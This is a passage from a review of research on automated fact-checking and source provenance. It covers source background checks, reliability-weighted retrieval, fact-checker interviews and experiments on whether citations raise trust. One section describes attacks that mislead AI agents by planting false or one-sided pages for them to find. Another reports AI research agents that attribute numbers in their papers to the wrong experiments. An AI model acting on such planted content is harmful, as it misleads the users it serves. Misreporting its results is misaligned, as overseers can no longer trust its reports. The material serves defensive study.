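Two years later, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, repeated the test on 200 outlets with a stored collection of 21,921 documents. The collection included the external pages that the volunteers had cited, so it should have contained much of the right evidence. All eight models reproduced less than 30 per cent of the facts. GPT-5-mini scored 27.8 per cent, slightly below GPT-3.5, though it contradicted the volunteers less often. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models,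 which may do better.

Even incomplete checks seemed useful to the 11 researchers who took part in Schlichtkrull's two experiments. They first answered questions from pairs of conflicting documents. On a five-point scale, they rated the difficulty of deciding which source to trust at 1.95 with background checks and 2.88 without. They then compared pairs of answers that GPT-4 had written from a single document, one with a check on the document's publisher and one without. They preferred the answer written with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one written without it in 26, and they rated the answers with checks as less misleading.

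These results measure how participants felt about the task and the answers, not whether people given background checks chose the right source more often. A confident but mistaken check could also make the choice feel easy. The count was much closer, at 69 to 56 with 95 ties, for which answer gave a better understanding of the topic. The paper reports this difference as significant, but a gap of 13 could easily be chance.

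Even with better models, background checks, like any chain of sources, must end at a source that has not itself been checked. Schlichtkrull concedes that they can establish trust only for users who already trust some sources. A check also describes the publisher in general, so it cannot show where a particular article got its facts.

### Weighting sources by estimated reliability

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses answers by a weighted vote among sources. For each question, a language model writes one answer per source, using only that source's documents, or "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. A second program discards answers that the documents do not support, and a third groups answers that mean the same thing. The system then adds up the source weights for each group and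 returns the answer with the highest total.

The system learns each source's weight from a set of practice questions, without needing the correct answers. Like a typical truth-discovery algorithm, it starts with equal weights and alternates between voting on the answers and revising the weights. After each vote it calculates w, the share of a source's answers that match the winning answers, leaving out any "I don't know". With N sources, the new weight is N × w − 1. Among five sources, one that agrees with the vote 80 per cent of the time gets a weight of 3, one that agrees 40 per cent gets 1, and one that agrees 20 per cent, as often as a random pick from five answers, gets zero.

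Hwang and colleagues report that this system outperformed ordinary retrieval when sources varied in reliability. However, it measures reliability by agreement among sources, so sources that copy one another can mislead it, as they can older truth-discovery algorithms. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) make this objection in *LaunderBench*.

Suppose two of the five sources are independent and answer all ten practice questions correctly, while the other three copy one another and get four wrong. The copiers win the vote on those four questions by three to two, so they match the winning answer on all ten and each get a weight of 4. The two accurate sources match it on only six and each get a weight of 2. In the next round, the copiers win by 12 to 4. To save computing time, the system can also consult only the sources it rates most reliable among those with relevant information. If it stops after three,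 it consults only the copiers.

### Agents that act on what they read

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that people can mislead an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as comparing prices or buying tickets) by publishing false or one-sided information for it to find. Most defences look for hidden commands in a page, so they cannot help when the page contains none. A false statement can look just like a true one, so if an airline ticket seller falsely promises a refund, the agent can discover the lie only by looking for evidence elsewhere.

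Schlichtkrull concludes that agents need to fact-check what they read, using the usual fact-checking pipeline with an added step for assessing sources. Agents could also consult published fact-checks, which benchmark designers try to exclude but which can quickly catch claims that have circulated before. The plan is weakest on provenance. Schlichtkrull knew of no work on agents that weigh evidence about a claim together with evidence about its source, and found little on how a system could explain why it distrusted a source.

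Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 misleading documents and asked whether each one should go into a summary for the user. Some versions included a fact-check, a warning about the source, or both.

| What the model received | Average share of misleading documents passed on | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Document only | 88% | 62–98% |
| Document and fact-check | 39% | 3–77% |
| Document and source warning | 15% | 0–50% |
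| Document, fact-check and warning | 5% | 0–32% |

Information about the source had more effect than information about the claim. That makes background checks look promising, but the models in this test were given ready-made fact-checks and warnings. An agent that had to write its own would face the low recall that both Schlichtkrull and Nichols et al. measured. The test also cannot distinguish good judgement from automatic rejection, because all 60 documents were misleading and a model could get a perfect score by rejecting anything with a warning attached. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, relayed 78 per cent of the documents without help and none with a warning.

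### What citation scores measure

Researchers who study attribution check whether the sources cited in an answer support it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Suppose an answer contains five statements and four citations. Three citations each fully support a different statement, the fourth leads to a page on the right topic that lacks the statement's figure, and the fifth statement has no citation. Precision is 75 per cent (three of four citations), and recall is 60 per cent (three of five statements).

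The two scores reflect different faults. A system can raise its precision by citing only its safest statements, but this lowers its recall. Both scores measure only whether the cited pages support the answer. An answer that repeated the windmill meme and cited three blog posts that also repeat it would score 100 per cent on both.

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) divided 1,485 Wikipedia articles about people into small claims and used GPT-4o-mini to look for support for them. They had first found that the model's judgments agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. They checked claims in an article's introduction against the rest of the article, and claims in the rest of the article against the cited sources that anyone can open online.

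In the Wikipedia articles studied, about 19 per cent of the claims in the introductions had no support in the rest of the article, and about 27 per cent of the later claims that were checked had no support in their cited sources. More than 80 per cent of the introductory claims could not be traced through the article to a cited source, mostly because the supporting sentences had no citation of their own. These claims may still be true, since the support may be in a printed book, behind a paywall or in a source cited a sentence earlier. But when a fact-checking system cites a Wikipedia introduction, as many can, its users often cannot trace the evidence any further.

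### Many pages, one origin

*LaunderBench* tests whether models detect that several pages depend on the same source. In one scenario, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of the fictional Veramoor. Their citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini described the date as widely documented, whereas Claude Opus traced it to the guess.

Jiao and colleagues built 100 such scenarios, each with five pages. In some, the pages form a single chain of citations. In others, they all cite the origin directly or form two chains that look independent but lead back to the same origin. The subjects are fictional, so the models cannot answer from memory. Another model judges whether each answer presents the claim as established. Ninety-six scenarios have a matching control in which at least two independent primary records support the claim, so a model that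 doubts everything fails the controls. *Attacks by Content* lacks this safeguard.

A model could score low on the weak-origin scenarios by reacting to the forum author's tone and ignoring the citations. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 more pairs in which all the pages have the same neutral style. The two versions in each pair differ only in two citations, which determine whether the pages trace back to one origin or two. The table shows the share of answers that presented the claim as established, for eight of the twelve models.

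| Model | Weak origin | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |
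| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus changed their answers substantially when the citations changed. Haiku and Sonnet have excellent results in the first column, but they seem to have reacted mainly to how the origin was worded. On the web, reacting to wording would protect users from a post whose author admits to guessing, but not from a guess written like an encyclopaedia entry.

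How cautious a model should be about a single neutral source is partly a policy choice, and Jiao and colleagues describe their own rule as conservative. The difference between the last two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone. GPT-5.5 did best on this measure, with a gap of 89 points. Opus never accepted a claim whose sources shared an origin, but it also rejected half of the claims with two origins.

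The models that failed often treated a claim's appearance on several pages as independent support. Among the six models that did worst on the weak-origin scenarios, 79 per cent of the answers that accepted the claim explicitly cited agreement between several sources. But when one page carried an editor's note saying that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, almost no model presented the claim as established.

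Many models could also identify the weak origin when asked, but did not use that judgement in an ordinary answer. GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 cases when asked directly. When it had to answer from its own summary of the pages, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. After the researchers added GPT-4o's own label for the evidence to the summary, only three did. Giving a model more detail was less reliable than stating the kind of evidence plainly. GPT-4o-mini still failed 22 of 30 scenarios when it had a complete map of the citations, but none when it was told what kind of evidence they provided.

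Jiao and colleagues split this work between two models. A strong model reads the pages once and labels the evidence, and a cheaper model writes the answer from a summary and the label. With labels from Claude Opus, four OpenAI models that had failed most of the weak-origin scenarios presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. The label worked equally well as a data field or a fixed English sentence. When the model instead wrote summaries freely, with an instruction to state how well grounded the claim was, the answering models again presented no weak claims as established, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 well-supported ones.

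### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

AI agents now run experiments and write research papers about them. The primary source for a number in such a paper is the file where the agent saved the result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers from a benchmark that asked nine agents to do original research on 15 problems, and labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand.

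Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as the result of something else. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that such misattributed numbers make up 81 per cent of all unsupported ones. One agent reported the standard deviation from a different experiment as its method's error. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken.

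The obvious automatic test is to search the files for the number. This test accepted every traceable claim, but it rejected only 13 per cent of unsupported claims (its specificity) on papers the researchers had held back for the final test. It accepted the other 87 per cent because their values appeared somewhere in the files. A program that matches quotations has the same weakness, which is why the windmill meme can pass it.

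The stricter checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around it in the file. The score is the count of shared words divided by √(a × b), where a is the count of distinct words in the paper's passage and b is the count in both passages combined. If the paper's passage has eight distinct words, the file's has six and they share four, then b is ten and the score is 4 ÷ √80, or about 0.45. The score must be at least 0.12. The checker also tries ten slightly altered numbers in place of the real one, such as 0.4573 for 0.4583, and certifies the claim only if the real number scores higher than all of them.

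In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in the files under a heading with the words "half chain entropy bits", scored the match at 0.38, and certified the claim. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

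On the held-back papers, 95% of the claims the checker certified were traceable (its precision), and it certified 34% of the traceable claims (its recall). In a paper with 100 numbers, 69 of them traceable, which is roughly the proportion in this test, the checker would certify about 25, only one or so of them wrongly. A user could accept these and use the time saved to check the other 75. But more than 40 of those 75 would also be traceable, so a user who took "not certified" to mean "false" would be wrong more often than right.

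The better balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Someone about to base a medical or financial decision on a single number would want high precision and could check an uncertified number by hand. Someone looking for mistakes in a long report could read everything the checker left uncertified and would miss few of them, but much of that work would be unnecessary.

A language model can take over part of that work. Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 97 per cent of the traceable claims that the researchers had not used for tuning. But across the whole sample it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, while the strict checker accepted at most seven. When both methods accepted a claim, they were right 51 times out of 52. Certification still means only that a number came from the result the paper describes, and the experiment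 behind that result may have been badly designed.

### Keeping provenance intact from retrieval to display

Combining these methods gives an outline of what a fact-checking system would have to record at each step. Only some of those steps have a tested method so far.

| Step | What the system should record or do | Is there a tested method? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a page | Save its text, address, date and publisher, under one consistent name | Yes for saving pages; consistent naming remains a problem |
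| Select a passage | Save the exact words, their position and the text around them | Yes for locating a quotation; no for deciding how much context to keep |
| Assess the publisher | Attach a background check with links to its evidence | Partly; the checks omit most of the facts that human reviewers include |
| Trace copies | Record which page drew on which | Partly; methods exist for databases and visible citations, but not for hidden copying on the open web |
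| Label the evidence | State whether the claim rests on a weak origin or on independent records | Yes, on fictional pages that show their citations |
| Write the answer | Pass the label unchanged to the model that writes | Yes, for one claim at a time |
| Link statements to evidence | Connect each statement to the passage or result behind it | Partly; the strict checker for numbers is precise but misses most traceable claims |
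| Display the result | Show the passages, their origins and the number of independent sources | Not as a complete record |

The order of the steps matters because a later step cannot restore information that an earlier one discarded. In the windmill experiment, for example, the extracts had lost David Hughes's name, so the system could not recover it when writing the justification. If the system had saved the whole article with the extract, it could have gone back to the full quotation to check who wrote it.

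Tracing copies is the largest gap. Every scenario in *LaunderBench* shows which page cites which, but people who repost a meme rarely say where they found it. Jiao and colleagues suggest combining links and quotations with publication dates, which show who came first, and similarities in wording. Any of these signals can be missing or wrong, so the system should store the result as an estimate. Jiao and colleagues also found that their label had no category for one sound source that many other pages repeat, such as a news agency report. They added a count of independent sources to the record to address this, but did not test it in their experiments.

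An AI agent could record the provenance of its own work as it goes instead of reconstructing it afterwards. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a proposal for research agents to log the files and experiments behind each claim. Under the proposal, a program would compare the agent's paper with the log, but the designers had not built or evaluated such a program.

A system can be unreliable even when each of its steps is reliable. If each of the eight steps preserved the record 95 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, only 66 per cent of claims would keep a complete record. None of these studies followed real claims through all eight steps, so the true figure is unknown.

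When a model is given labels for whether its evidence is independent, labeling errors can carry over into its answers. Jiao and colleagues deliberately used a weak model to label the evidence, and it wrongly marked 41 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios as independent. The four models that wrote the answers then presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. A user who sees only the finished answer cannot tell whether the label was wrong, so the display also has to include the pages and citations on which the label is based.

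## What professional fact-checkers need from automated tools

Professional fact-checkers normally name the documents they used in their articles and explain how these lead to the verdict, so that readers can repeat the check. Automated systems tend to lose this information. In interviews, fact-checkers say they want software to show its sources and reasoning in much the same way, but researchers have mostly concentrated on getting the verdict right.

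### Ten interviews on five continents

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten people from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas in June and July 2024. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations, and two were freelance investigative journalists who used to work for one. The researchers asked each person to go through a claim they had recently checked, which usually brings out more detail than asking about the job in general.

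Greta Warren then read the transcripts line by line and gave each point a short label, or code, such as "triangulate verdicts". The team grouped the codes into themes and revised them as they went. For example, they first filed running several AI tools on the same item under "multi-tool usage". Later interviews showed that some people did this because the tools gave conflicting uncertainty scores, so the team made the need for explanations of uncertainty a separate theme. No new themes appeared after the eighth interview.

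Ten interviews can reveal common needs but cannot measure how common they are. Ten randomly chosen interviews would miss a need shared by three in ten fact-checkers only about 3 per cent of the time, but would miss one shared by one in ten 35 per cent of the time. In the paper's table of themes, nine of the ten participants talked about replicability, meaning that others can repeat the check (all ten did, according to the text). Even in a random sample, nine out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100.

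This sample was not random. All the interviews were in English, three participants worked in Poland, and volunteers may have stronger views on AI than their colleagues. But Roberts and Koliska, who interviewed 51 fact-checkers at 41 organisations, write that fact-checking organisations increasingly share norms and practices. A small sample is more informative about a profession whose members work in similar ways.

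### From the claim to its primary sources

The participants were least demanding about software that finds claims to check. It saves them time, and they can easily ignore a bad suggestion. Most did not care how it worked. One Nigerian journalist had watched Full Fact's tool for live debates and inferred that it picked out figures and words such as "highest" and "lowest". Missed claims are harder to notice than bad suggestions, and Warren and colleagues warn that the software could magnify existing biases in what gets checked.

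Participants were much stricter about evidence, which they saw as the core of the job. They looked for primary sources such as court documents, official statements, datasets, recordings of an event, or the person who seemed to have started the claim. For migration statistics, a Polish fact-checker would go to the migration authorities instead of a newspaper that quotes them. A Ukrainian journalist avoided news articles because "media will provide interpretation". Another Polish participant checked whether a dataset covered the right period, whether anyone had criticised its methods or altered the data, and whether it answered the question.

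Fact-checkers also compare their sources with one another. Warren and colleagues contrast this with automated systems, which mostly rely on secondary sources such as news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks, and classify each document separately as supporting or refuting the claim. Suppose a ministry's table and a newspaper disagree about how many people moved to a country last year. A system that classifies them separately records one as supporting the claim and the other as refuting it. A fact-checker who compares them may discover that the newspaper counted visa applications instead of arrivals.

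The criticism that systems analyse documents separately applies more to older systems than newer ones. ClaimCheck, for example, analyses its page summaries together. Systems still commonly rely on secondary sources, and both pieces of evidence in the windmill example were other people's fact-checks.

Professional fact-checkers use old fact-checks to find evidence, whereas an automated system that retrieves one may treat it as the evidence. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a mainstream British news organisation in late 2021 for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*. One said that an earlier fact-check was a common starting point for an unfamiliar subject because its links led to the original documents.

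The two organisations also differed in what they counted as good evidence. Full Fact generally started from documents and called experts when a claim was broad or technical. The news organisation called experts by default, because it wanted to protect its reputation for impartiality by attributing judgements to somebody else. The experts also need checking, and Full Fact looks at their qualifications, their earlier statements and any stake they have in the matter. One interviewee described groups whose names suggest concern about the climate but which are coalitions of coal producers.

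Some of what fact-checkers ask for would not improve their evidence. One at the news organisation wanted software to suggest sources that other journalists had used as credible "10 times in the last month". This would save time, but journalists in a hurry may have copied the source from one another, so ten uses could reflect a single judgement. Interviewees themselves worried about bias from reusing the same sources.

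### What a tool would have to show

Warren and colleagues list what fact-checkers want to know at each stage.

| Stage | What the tool should show |
|---|---|
| Finding claims | The search keywords and the features that made a claim stand out |
| Finding evidence | The terms searched, the sources consulted, why each document is relevant and how credible its source is |
| Reaching a verdict | The evidence used, the reasoning that links it to the verdict and the causes of any uncertainty |
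| Publishing | Enough detail to repeat the check, adjusted to the verdict and the context |

Fact-checkers find a list of all the sources a tool consulted more useful than a list of only those it cited. If a tool shows only the pages it cites, a fact-checker cannot tell whether it searched the official statistics and found nothing or never looked there. Participants also need to know what information is missing, because that determines whom they call. The Ukrainian journalist, for instance, once asked environmental experts whether a number was realistic. A verdict of "not enough evidence" is little help unless the tool also identifies what is missing.

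The fact-checkers wanted a tool's process described in terms of their own work. An American journalist recalled a tool whose makers had explained it in a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which few journalists would understand. The journalist would have preferred to read that the tool had searched all of a person's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords.

Confidence scores got a mixed reception. One participant asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare percentage would make the tool less convincing but welcomed the idea of a reason, such as the data coming from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Yet an unexplained number can also sway professionals. An Indian fact-checker described being 50 per cent sure that something was AI-generated and growing more confident because a detector agreed.

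Five participants cross-checked such results, for example by running one image through several detectors. This helps less if the detectors were trained on similar data and make the same errors. Seven of the ten participants wanted to know what data a tool was trained on, mainly to allow for its biases and gaps.

Participants disagreed about whether an explanation has to match how the software reached its verdict. Three wanted clues that readers could understand, even if the software had worked differently, while the American journalist worried about a tool "hallucinating the methodology". Fact-checkers' own articles do not fully match how the research was done either. Research can be chaotic, as one participant put it, but the article presents orderly steps from evidence to verdict, and readers can still judge whether each step holds.

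A similar standard might be acceptable for a tool's reasoning, since a fact-checker can compare it with the evidence, but not for its record of the search. An invented list of databases would hide the gaps the fact-checker needs to find.

### Tools in the newsroom since 2019

Miranda, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room*, asked 11 BBC journalists to try a system on claims they supplied. The system searched a collection of news articles and showed up to five sentences that supported the claim, five that refuted it and five that were merely related, along with an overall verdict. The journalists tested 67 claims and received 488 sentences. They judged 59 per cent of the sentences relevant and 58 per cent correctly labelled, but only 42 per cent of the overall verdicts correct. Overall verdicts of "refuted" were correct 26 per cent of the time.

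Warren and colleagues cite this test as showing that the tool classified 59 per cent of claims correctly and that 58 per cent of its evidence was relevant. The two figures are swapped, an error that also appears in the introduction of the original paper. Both figures describe sentences, not claims.

The test predates today's language models, so its figures are a poor guide to current accuracy. But it is still informative that the journalists called the system helpful even though most of its verdicts were wrong. They could read the sentences, open the full articles and ignore the verdict.

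Fact-checkers now use AI routinely, though mostly for supporting tasks such as research and translation. In February 2026, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a membership body based at the Poynter Institute in the United States, surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries, over three-quarters of its members. Its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) found that 77.4 per cent use AI for research and information gathering and 55.5 per cent use it for translation. Only 5.8 per cent expect AI to take the leading role in their work within three years, down from 12.9 per cent a year earlier.

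Tools that researchers build for fact-checkers often fail to reach them. *From Trust to Truth* (2025), based on interviews in Germany and Ukraine, describes Digger, a project at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. After at least three or four years, the broadcaster was still not satisfied with the tool and could not fully use it in its routine work. None of the media teams mentioned older tools from such partnerships among the tools they use.

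General-purpose chatbots have reached newsrooms more easily, but they again make it hard to tell where information comes from. For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries. Participants used language models as assistants and kept people in charge of the work. They reported that sources were hard to trace and that the models invented statements and performed unevenly across languages.

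Language was also perhaps the biggest obstacle for the participants in *Show Me the Work*. The Nigerian journalist said that most AI tools did not understand African accents, while an Argentine fact-checker praised a transcription tool made by Argentinians. Two participants saw an advantage, because deepfakes in their languages were also worse and so easier to spot. In the IFCN survey, 36.5 per cent of organisations named poor support for languages other than English as a barrier. That figure includes organisations that work in English, so the share among the others is probably higher.

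Cost was a barrier for 48.9 per cent. Three-quarters of the organisations had budgets below $500,000, and the larger models that handle less common languages better tend to require a subscription or expensive computers. Fact-checkers who work in those languages may therefore be the least able to pay for the models they need.

### Replicability as a published standard

Organisations that want to join the IFCN must satisfy independent assessors on 31 criteria. To meet the commitment to transparency of sources in the IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, they must identify the source of all significant evidence in their published checks, with links where possible, in enough detail for readers to repeat the work. They must use the best available primary sources and explain any use of secondary ones. They must also check each key element of a claim against more than one named source,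 unless only one source is relevant, and disclose interests that could affect a source's accuracy.

Under these rules, a fact-checker who relied on the two tea sellers in the microplastics example would have had to disclose what those sources sell. The rule about several sources doesn't require them to have obtained their information independently, so two newspapers that reprint the same agency report would satisfy it. The preference for primary sources mostly solves this problem by directing the fact-checker to whatever the agency relied on.

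Some organisations repeat a fact-check before publishing it. At Full Fact, a reviewer rebuilds all the evidence, and at least three people work on every article, according to interviews by Procter and colleagues. Smaller teams would struggle to do this, and 35.5 per cent of organisations in the IFCN survey had five or fewer full-time employees. A tool that ran a second search and reported any differences could take over part of the reviewer's job if it kept a reliable record of where it had looked.

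Readers cannot always fully replicate a fact-check, because the code lets fact-checkers withhold a source's identity when revealing it would endanger the person, though they must still give as much detail as is safe. Suppose an official confirms anonymously that a leaked document is genuine. An editor who knows the official's name can repeat the check, but readers have to trust the organisation. Like readers, software that retrieves the article cannot distinguish a carefully vetted anonymous source from an invented one.

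The British news organisation also avoids linking directly to false posts because it does not want to send readers to them. This makes it harder to confirm that the fact-checkers quoted the claim fairly.

Three participants in *Show Me the Work* said they preferred tools that were free or open, rather than paid, because readers could use them too. Free tools can still become unavailable. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which fact-checkers had used to monitor social media, so nobody can now rerun a search made with it.

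Language models add the problem that the same question can produce different answers. One possible remedy is an open model, which anyone can download and keep. Researchers have called for such models partly for reproducibility. Wolfe and Mitra extend the discussion to fact-checking organisations in *The Implications of Open Generative Models in Human-Centered Data Science Work*.

Readers can sometimes verify a fact-check even if they cannot repeat the search behind it. A Polish fact-checker wanted deepfake detectors to provide timestamps and screenshots of the suspicious moments in a video. Readers without access to the detector could then examine those moments themselves, though they would not learn what the detector had missed.

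Readers also need to know that a tool was involved. Of the 130 organisations that answered IFCN's question about disclosure, 40 per cent said they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, 4.6 per cent said they do not, and 51.5 per cent said the question did not apply. An organisation that uses AI only to find evidence may not count that as a significant part, even though the choice of search tool can determine which evidence it finds.

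### Are professionals a guide to what readers need?

Professional fact-checkers know which databases to consult and have editors who look for mistakes. A record of every search term may be indispensable to them but useless to someone who wants a quick answer. Participants in *Show Me the Work* distinguished between the explanations they needed and those they would give to readers, and they knew that some readers would remember only the word "true" or "false". The paper also cites an experiment by Vera Schmitt and others in which written explanations helped lay people identify false information but did not help journalists.

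Profess fact-checkers and other readers share some needs. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of people checking articles based on data, 12 of 22 participants trusted the AI more when manual tools agreed with it and less when the numbers conflicted. Professionals compare detectors in a similar way. In *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions*, Heuer (2025) found that more than two-thirds of 34 misinformation researchers supported helping people find sources for claims, but this is expert opinion about what readers need.

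A tool could serve both groups by giving a short answer with a link to the full record. But the fact-checkers Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed said that audiences increasingly ask chatbots to check claims directly. Those answers are private, so no journalist will open the record for the reader.

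## Experiments on whether citations raise trust

People who ask a chatbot to check a claim rarely repeat the search themselves, so the citations beside the answer may be their only sign of where it came from. Several research groups have tested how citations affect trust by randomly assigning people to see answers with or without them. Two experiments found that citations raise trust a little, and a third found no clear difference between answers with and without source icons. In the studies that tracked whether people opened the citations, they left most of them unopened.

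### How much trust links add

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) collected Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. They kept the wording of the answers the same and changed only what appeared around it. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults each rated all nine answers. One group of 814 people saw plain text, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable reference links. The other groups saw different designs, including one that highlighted doubtful statements.

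Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend who was interested in the topic.

Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. The main analysis overstates the certainty of these estimates because it treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral also reshuffled the group labels 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce effects this large. This happened in 3 per cent of the reshuffles for trust and 4.4 per cent for sharing. The effect of links on trust is therefore probably real, but it could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

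Highlighting uncertain statements affected trust more than links did, lowering it by 0.16 points on average. The drop was larger when the page highlighted only the uncertain statements and not the well-supported ones.

The effect of links also varied by question and was statistically significant for only three of the nine. One of the three was about government policy to fight inflation. Google's answer included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Links therefore raised trust in a partly wrong answer, even though readers could have found the mistake by checking one of its sources.

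In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had about 300 participants each type in ten questions of their own, which GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers in square brackets. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. Participants could not tell from the bracketed numbers what the five sources were or whether they were independent.

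GPT-4 wrote each answer without using the cited pages. The website then searched Google for pages that matched the answer and cited the top results. Even a relevant citation was therefore only a page on the same topic, and nobody had established that it supported the answer.

### Source labels compared with no label

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, a survey of 1,000 American AI users and an experiment with 5,151 more. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, at the time of the research.

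Each participant in the experiment studied one screenshot of a conversation for at least 30 seconds. The user in the screenshot asked about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. Under the answer, participants saw one of five indicators or nothing. One indicator was a row of source icons, and another combined the icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on the best care for a snake plant". The other three showed the chatbot's confidence as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage.

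Participants rated the answer's accuracy, their trust in the chatbot, their overall impression of it and whether it gave them enough information to judge the answer. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust and overall impression again.

Neither source design made a significant difference to trust compared with showing no indicator. Source icons earned significantly more trust than confidence percentages, by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary between people), but that may be because the percentages lowered trust. The paper also reports no significant advantage for either source design over the no-indicator group on the other three first ratings. The icons with a sentence scored highest for sufficient information, at 3.50 out of 5, but the reported advantage was over the confidence bubble, at 3.34.

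| Experiment | Comparison | Scale | Difference in trust | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Links or no links | 1–7 | +0.09 | About 0.07 |
| Ding and colleagues | One citation or none | 1–10 | +0.37 | About 0.16 |
| Ding and colleagues | Five citations or none | 1–10 | +0.44 | About 0.19 |
| Warren and colleagues | Source icons or no indicator | 1–5 | Not significant | Not reported |

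The last row is compatible with the others. Most of the 5,151 participants saw a confidence indicator. Judging by the paper's statistics, only about 1,040 people were in the icons-only and no-indicator groups combined. With roughly 520 people in each, the experiment would usually have missed an effect as small as Li and Aral's, and could have missed one the size of Ding's. The icons were also weaker than real citations because participants couldn't open them.

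Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, and correctness accounted for almost half of the variation in trust. This is unsurprising, because a person who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an indicator to judge it. Chatbot users are rarely told whether an answer is right, so the ratings participants gave before they found out are closer to ordinary use.

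In those first ratings, participants barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, giving them average accuracy scores of 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5. One incorrect answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high for the blood pressure drug. The topic affected trust more than any indicator did. Participants trusted the medical answers less than the gardening answers, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

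### Do people notice bad citations?

Li and Aral also tested invalid links. For seven of the nine questions, they prepared a second version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. They left out the inflation and vaccine questions because Google's citations for those were already faulty. Each person in the links group saw three answers with a bad link and four without. Trust in the answers with a bad link was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

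This result can easily be overstated, because only one link in each answer was bad and the rest worked. The bad link also looked the same as a working one until somebody clicked on it. It is worrying that one hidden fault did not reduce trust, but people might react differently to an answer whose citations were all invented and had no working links.

For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced all citations with pages retrieved for other people's questions. They found in a regression analysis that these random citations lowered trust by 0.27 points compared with relevant ones, and concluded that citation quality matters.

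The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why only one found an effect. Ding's participants chose their own questions, so they may have known more about the topics and been better able to recognize a suitable source. They could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number, whereas people have to click a broken link to discover that it is broken. Every citation in Ding's random group was unrelated to the answer. The ratings also measured different things. Li and Aral's five items are mostly about the content of the answer, and a person can find a dead link without thinking that the statement beside it is inaccurate or incomplete. Ding's single rating of trust could more easily reflect a general feeling that something is wrong.

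However, Ding's participants probably did not notice the random citations often enough to explain the result. A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until someone moved the mouse over it, and participants did that for only about 10 per cent of the answers with citations. To lower the overall average by 0.27 points, trust in those answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. Trust in the answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Trust also did not fall significantly on the questions that followed a check. Most of the difference must therefore have come from something else, perhaps chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw relevant ones.

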